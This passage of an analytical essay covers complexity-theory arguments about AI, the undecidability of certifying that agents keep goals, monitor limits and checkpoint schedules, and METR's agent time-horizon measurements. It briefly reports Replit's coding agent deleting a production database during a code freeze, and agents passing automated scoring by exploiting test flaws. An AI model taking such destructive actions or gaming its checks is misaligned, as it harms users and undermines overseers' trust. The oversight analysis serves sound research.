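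The mistake resembles calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether the formula has only two literals per clause, which would make it solvable in polynomial time. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, and this excludes most of the distributions that the proof allows.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, because they gave the engineer favourable conditions. Guerzhoy replies that they made the problem easier in some ways but did not rule out having made it harder in others. Requiring one method to succeed on every distribution is much stricter than requiring it to succeed on human data.

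### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy sees three barriers to repairing the proof. The first is that a reduction to learning human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

A researcher might instead use encryption as an example of human behaviour that no method can learn, since people can follow encryption algorithms. If someone encrypts each message with a new secret random key, no learner can predict the result without the key. But this is a property of encryption, and we can infer little about human thought from it. Learning could become much easier if the training data included the person's written working, or Python code for the algorithms people use.

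The third barrier is that every learning method has built-in assumptions, known as inductive biases. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but a method can do very well on problems that suit its assumptions. Convolutional networks, for example, suit natural images particularly well. A proof that human behaviour cannot be learned would have to show that no practical method has assumptions that suit it.

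Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* studies which distributions trained models can produce. A distribution is sampleable if a fast program can generate examples from it. A stricter requirement is that a fast program can also calculate each example's probability. For example, a program can easily multiply two random 1,000-digit primes and print the product, but no known fast method can tell whether a given 2,000-digit number could have been one of its outputs. Fortnow models machine learning as producing distributions that meet the stricter requirement, even when the training data come from one that is only sampleable. In this account, a model can use probabilities to handle patterns that it cannot compute exactly.

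A version of Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. In another paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against language models into five kinds, according to whether they claim that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the models can represent, or not a computation at all. He finds that many of them, including the Ingenia theorem, are really about learning.

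The same paper argues that assuming P differs from NP may beg the question. A physical process produced human beings, so if producing them is intractable, either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. This argument is less convincing than the paper's main objection, because intractability describes how difficulty grows with problem size and doesn't give the probability of a single event at one size.

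Van Rooij and colleagues have good grounds for the narrower conclusion that no fast learning method works for every source of data that a short program can predict, unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms. This rules out arguing that human-level AI is inevitable on the grounds that some method can learn anything. Guerzhoy has shown that they haven't proved human behaviour is one of the hard sources. He hasn't shown, or claimed to show, that human behaviour is easy to learn.

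### Tractability as a test for theories of the mind

Van Rooij and colleagues mainly want to change how cognitive scientists use computation. They reject what they call makeism, the belief that engineers can build human cognition and that doing so would explain it. They propose using complexity theory to test explanations of the mind without building anything.

The test assumes that thinking is a form of computation. People have limited time and brain capacity, so whatever they compute must be tractable. In September 2026, van Rooij restated this as the claim that cognitive functions are a subset of tractable functions, which are a subset of computable ones. A theory that implies people compute an intractable function needs revision.

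Suppose a researcher theorises that people always find the shortest route for their errands. Finding that route is the travelling salesman problem, so the theory fails the test if P differs from NP. The researcher could revise it to apply only to short lists of errands. Once the distances are known, Held and Karp's method takes about 16,000 steps for eight errands and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 40. Under the revised theory, people should stop finding the shortest route as the list grows, which an experiment can check. The researcher could instead propose that people look for a route that is short enough.

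A theory can pass the tractability test and still be wrong. Many tractable algorithms sort a list with the same result, so neither tractability nor the sorted list shows which one a person used. A good theory can also fail the test if the researcher defines the problem too broadly and people meet only its easier instances.

This approach doesn't depend on the Ingenia theorem, which is about an engineer's search for a program that imitates people. The test is about the computations that people carry out, so van Rooij and colleagues can be right about it even if their conclusion about the engineer's search doesn't follow.

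### Rice's theorem

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, proves that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible agent, whether it will keep a given goal for an unlimited future. Rijo reported on the preprint in November 2026 in *No algorithm can certify AI agents keep their goals, SUSTech paper argues*. The headline omits two important conditions, that the algorithm must be correct for every possible agent and that it must decide about an unlimited future.

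Results of this kind go back to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this in every case. The proof follows the same pattern as the earlier argument about programs K and N. If one program could always predict whether a program halts, a second program could use it to get a prediction about its own behaviour and then do the opposite.

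Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs compute. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided that it depends only on a program's outputs and not on how someone wrote it. "Outputs 1 for at least one input" is such a property, but "has fewer than 1,000 lines" isn't. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a checker R can decide whether any program has property Q. Assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks Q. If it has Q, apply the same argument to the opposite property.
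2. Choose a program Y that has Q.
3. For any program P and input x, write a program Z that first runs P on x, ignores the result and then runs Y on Z's own input.
4. If P halts on x, Z gives the same outputs as Y and has Q. If P never halts, Z runs forever on every input and lacks Q.

R's answer about Z would therefore solve the halting problem for P and x, which is impossible.

Li and colleagues use a similar construction. Their agent's goal is to choose action 0 at every step. At each step it also simulates one more instruction of some program P, and if P ever halts, the agent switches permanently to action 1. The agent therefore keeps to its goal forever exactly when P never halts. Suppose P searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Certifying the agent would then amount to proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproved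 since 1742.

Adding more automated checkers doesn't help, because a single program could simulate all of them together.

### Agents that developers can certify

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude that theorems of this type rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. That is true of a single method that has to judge every program, but a developer usually needs a guarantee for one agent or one restricted design. Brcic and Yampolskiy also note that some impossibility theorems rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. There are several ways around this one:

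- Limited memory: an agent with 30 bits of memory has about a billion possible states. In a fixed environment with no randomness, a checker can run it until it starts to loop.
- Limited time: under the same conditions, a checker can simulate the agent for any set number of steps.
- Permission to abstain: a checker can certify the agents it can prove safe and answer "don't know" for the rest.
- A filter: a developer can add a component that replaces every action 1 with action 0. The agent then never takes action 1, whether or not P halts.

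Since every real computer has limited memory, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to any agent that people can build. Checking a large agent can still be impractical, because deciding whether a compactly described agent will ever reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a plan exists.

These methods also need an exact description of the goal and a reliable model of the environment. Li and colleagues' theorem assumes both, but developers of language-model agents rarely have either. A proof that an agent never takes action 1 is of little use if nobody knows which of its real actions count as action 1.

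### Information that the agent's record lacks

Li and colleagues prove a second result, which does not depend on computing power. Suppose a coding agent has to update a particular service and can reach it only through an alias, a name that points to the real address. If someone changes where the alias points, the agent may update the wrong service while receiving the same responses. The agent's record is then the same whether or not the alias was changed, so a monitor that reads only that record must give the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one.

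More computation cannot solve this problem, but an ordinary program could do the check if it had authenticated information about which service the alias reaches. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for any point where such outside information or judgement enters. Their result applies only where two possible runs leave the same record but differ in whether the agent kept its goal, and someone has to establish that such runs exist for each deployment.

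Neither result shows that the outside check has to come from a person. A database can confirm an address, for example, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that people can do what algorithms cannot. Their conclusion that human judgement is indispensable also depends on a premise that is not a theorem about computation, namely that people or institutions should have the authority to set and change an agent's goals.

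### A checkpoint every 13 steps

The news report also highlighted a rule of one checkpoint every 13 steps. Li and colleagues assume that each step is correct with probability at least p, given that all earlier steps since the last checkpoint were correct. They choose a target τ, the minimum acceptable probability that a stretch between checkpoints contains no error. The longest stretch that meets the target is ln τ ÷ ln p steps, rounded down, the formula Sinha and colleagues used for compounding errors. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the result is 13, since 0.95¹³ is about 0.513 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.488. These values of p and τ are only illustrations, and the result changes greatly with them.

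| Accuracy per step | 50% target | 90% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 steps | 2 steps | None |
| 99% | 68 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |

A 50 per cent target is very low for most work, because nearly half of all 13-step stretches could contain an error before the check. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends mainly on the checks. Li and colleagues assume that each check finds and corrects an error 99 per cent of the time and never spoils correct work. A task of 100 steps with eight checkpoints then has at least a 96.2 per cent chance of passing them all without an uncorrected error. If the checks corrected only half of the errors, this guarantee would fall to about 11 per cent.

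Real checks may be much less reliable than the example assumes. Li and colleagues cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

The model doesn't show that eight checks are better than one. With a single check at the end, its upper limit on the chance of an uncorrected error is about 1 per cent. Li and colleagues warn against ranking the two schedules by these figures, because one figure counts a failure at any checkpoint and the other counts only the final result. It may also be much harder to correct 100 steps of work at the end than 13 at a time. The strongest reason for checking earlier is that some actions can't be undone. Li and colleagues cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database during a code freeze, and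 recommend a check before any such action, regardless of the formula's result.

### The hard cases and the agents people build

A method that has to work in every case fails if there is a single bad one, and the two proofs differ in how realistic their bad cases are. Nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything like the data from Perfect-vs-Chance. The agent in Li and colleagues' proof is more familiar, since it behaves much like a coding agent that runs a program and starts a different task when the program finishes. A certifier that had to work for every agent that can run code would therefore face the halting problem or, if memory is limited, an intractable version of it.

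But developers choose which agents to build. They can limit an agent's running time, filter its actions or reject any design they cannot check, although each restriction may make the agent less useful. An engineer who wants to imitate people cannot choose an easier version of human behaviour and can only look for a learning method that suits it. Neither theorem shows whether a fast method exists.

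## Measured time horizons of AI agents

Researchers have to test existing agents to find out how much they can do, because proofs about every possible agent don't show this. METR, a non-profit organisation, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate. At a 50 per cent success rate, the longest time horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Most of the tasks involve software, and the estimate for each agent is very imprecise.

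### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, which has four main steps:

1. Researchers collect self-contained tasks that a program can score. The current suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours.
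2. Skilled professionals do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it generally relies on an expert's estimate.
3. Each agent attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates, using the logarithm of human time.

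The curve gives the probability p that an agent succeeds on a task that takes a person t minutes:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ).

When t equals h, p is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 120 minutes, this is 30 minutes when β is 1 and 12 minutes when β is 0.6.

A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours.

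### The figures and their precision

The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-measured older models on the current suite. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
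| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours |

In January 2026 METR estimated that the longest time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

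The first four figures predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that its program had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat and raised the 50 per cent time horizons of strong models. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

The shape of the curve has a large effect on the estimate because the suite has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, METR has human times for just five of those, and none is longer than 30 hours. Results on very short tasks can therefore change the estimate for a strong agent. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this only improved the results, the 50 per cent time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the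 best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR moved to the current suite. Opus 4.6's estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has published, mainly because the model did unusually well on a few public machine-learning tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data for 2025 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that determined the results for that year's leading models.

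Scoring can also require judgement, because an agent may pass the automatic test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could noticeably change a strong agent's time horizon.

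The doubling time is more reliable than any single estimate of a time horizon. If every task took people twice as long, every time horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human times, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could still raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

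METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, reported that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

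### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then follows the same curve as radioactive decay:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps, each with a small chance of failure, and the agent could not recover from a mistake. The same arithmetic applies to compounding errors in the Tower of Hanoi.

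In this model, the 80 per cent time horizon is always about 0.322 (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) times the 50 per cent horizon. Ord tested this ratio on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found a reasonable match, but it fits later models on METR's original suite less well. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Predicted 80% time horizon | METR's 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
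| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

With a half-life of 289 minutes, Opus 4.5 should complete about 94 per cent of 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 80 per cent.

### Why the prediction fails

Part of the mismatch may come from METR's curve. METR (2026) warns that the 80 per cent figure is not an independent measurement, because the same two-parameter curve produces both figures. If the curve is too flat, the 50 per cent figure will be too high and the 80 per cent figure too low, and METR had not yet corrected its mistake when it published the Opus 4.5 figures. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50 per cent time horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent one by up to 100 per cent. If both extremes applied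 to Opus 4.5, its time horizons would be 188 and 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29. This is close to Ord's prediction, but it combines the largest changes in each direction and isn't an estimate.

Another possibility is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t ÷ λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the time scale and k describes how the risk changes. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant rate because of this result.

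A k of 0.6 would give Opus 4.5 an 80 per cent time horizon of about 44 minutes, still well above METR's figure of 27 minutes. Matching that figure would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected an unusually low k for Opus 4.5 and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. He suggests that the data for any one model may be too noisy to explain the difference.

A third explanation keeps the risk constant within each task but lets it differ between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Its success rate is 80 per cent on 21-minute tasks and 50 per cent on 118-minute tasks, so the ratio of the two lengths is 0.18. The risk seems to fall with length because the agent fails most of the difficult tasks early, and its remaining successes are mainly on the easier ones. Ord described this possibility in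 a footnote to his original paper.

In METR's data, tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance on every task, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3 per cent of the time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) uses a statistical model that allows for such differences. In that model, the 80 per cent time horizon changed by about a factor of ten depending on whether it referred to a task of typical difficulty or to all tasks of a given length.

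Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve does not determine how the risk changes within a task. When the 80 per cent time horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent one, as it is for Opus 4.5, the curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises.

Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about how an agent's risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding twice on the same one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. If the risk rises, succeeding twice on the one-hour task is more likely than succeeding once on the two-hour task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the results suggested a rising risk. But on the current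 suite, none of the strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

The test assumes that repeated attempts are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for longer. METR's data cannot confirm the last assumption because they do not include the same task at two lengths. An apparent rise in risk could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs.

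Ord did not claim that the half-life rule was exact or that it applied beyond METR's tasks. The choice of curve matters most for agents that must be very reliable. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99 per cent time horizon only one-twentieth as long as METR's does. METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks.

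### Beyond software tasks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer, although much of the data was weaker. Time horizons followed similar exponential trends across these domains but differed greatly in length. They were roughly as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

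Even within software, human time doesn't always predict whether a model will succeed. OpenAI found that the price of jobs in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming tasks, did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect hours of work. In its analysis of modelling assumptions, METR also calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how difficult a task is for a model.

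METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them unrealistic, partly because a program can score every one and none involves working with other agents. He also considers the group of people METR timed too small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges many of the differences from real work and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

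Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The internal data are more direct evidence about those workplaces than METR's suite, but the comparison isn't exact because employees choose which tasks to give an agent and may judge success differently.

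A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for many uses. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's headline figure for Mythos therefore reveals little about reliability. METR agrees that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more.

### Human time and computational complexity

METR measures how long people take to solve one instance of a problem, while computational complexity describes how the work grows as instances get larger. A task can therefore be quick for a person even if the general problem is intractable. A person can solve the six-person menu puzzle in a few minutes, although it is an instance of 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

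Other tasks take people a long time but are computationally trivial. At one move per second, a person would need 12 days to finish a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, but a program can work out each move in constant time. METR excludes work that people could easily split up, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The Tower of Hanoi could arguably be split up too. The position after any number of moves can be calculated directly, so a thousand people could each write down about a thousand of the moves.

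The time a person takes to complete a task includes reading instructions, recalling facts, typing and fixing mistakes, which may take an agent much more or much less effort. Human completion time is a practical way to rank similar tasks, but two tasks that take a person the same time may have nothing else in common.

METR's suite is unlikely to include the hardest computational instances. Each task needs a human completion time, so it must be something that people have done or that an expert thinks they could do in a reasonable time. Agents can keep improving on such tasks without contradicting any worst-case theorem.

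### Why a trend has no ceiling and a theorem has no date

An exponential trend has no maximum, but the early part of an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks almost the same. METR has seen no slowdown that would help locate a ceiling, and notes that small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of it. The trend line therefore cannot show whether time horizons will level off at a week, at a year or not at all.

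Forecasts based on the trend depend heavily on the growth rate. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings away. Agents would reach it around May 2027 if the time horizon doubled every four months, but not until spring 2028 if it doubled every seven. METR's extrapolation of the long-run trend gave 2030. In a forecast by the AI Futures Project, changing one assumption about how quickly growth accelerates can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The meaning of a time horizon of several months is also unclear, because most projects of that length involve working with other people, and none of the tasks in METR's suite do.

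Worst-case theorems can't be used to predict when, or whether, an agent will reach a given level of skill, because they contain nothing about hardware, training or the tasks people want done. The 1981 proof about chess on n×n boards, for example, remained true after programs started beating the best human players. To derive a ceiling on time horizons from such a theorem, researchers would have to show that longer tasks in METR's suite contain increasingly large, hard instances of a precisely defined problem.
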